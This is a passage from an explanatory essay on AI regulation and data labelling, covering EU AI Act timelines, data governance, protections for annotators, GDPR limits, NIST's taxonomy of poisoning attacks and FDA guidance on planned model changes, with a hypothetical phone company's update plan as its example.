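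Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider might claim this exemption for a learning system by arguing that monthly updates with new labels leave its design unchanged, even though a year of them could make it behave quite differently. The regulation also treats some systems that meet the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The duty to address feedback loops seems to remain, because it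 is in a different paragraph.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 10 Data and Data Governance* reproduces the rule that data management must cover the data's origin and operations such as labelling and aggregation. VDE, a German engineering association, says the Act's technical documentation must describe labelling procedures, versioning and traceability, among other things. Neither requirement gives annotators the right to dispute an instruction. The 2026 regulation also lets providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct certain harmful biases. A company might use this provision to check whether its labels disadvantage a minority, but only under strict safeguards.

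Annotators may get more protection from the Act's rules on managing workers. Annex III, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists AI that allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or evaluates their performance. The European Commission gives the example of a platform that ranks self-employed service providers, which is high-risk because the ranking affects who gets work. Software that decides which annotators receive tasks could fall under the same rules. Article 14 would then require that a person can overrule it, which might have helped the Venezuelan worker who lost his account without learning why. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes in its summary of the Commission's draft guidelines that routine tools with little impact can fall outside the high-risk category. A simple percentage of correct gold labels may not count as AI, and it is unclear how far the rules would help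 annotators outside the EU.

Human involvement can reduce people's legal protection. Wilson and colleagues point out that some rights under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". The phone company's customers could therefore lose a right to an explanation if an employee is involved, even one who approves everything.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes AI 100-2, a voluntary taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which had a new edition in 2025. It classifies poisoning attacks by what the attacker controls, including whether they can change labels, and describes defences such as data cleaning and robust training. A security team could use the taxonomy to check for types of attack it has overlooked. The taxonomy covers the security critique but not who should decide what a correct label is.

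Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on planned changes to medical AI suits monthly updates better. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may need a new application.

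The phone company has no such regulator, but it could copy the idea. In January, it could publish a plan that allows monthly updates to teach the assistant about new tariffs and improve its tone, but not to raise the refund limit or change how it handles cancellations. A named person would have to decide on those changes separately, after annotators and customers had a chance to object.
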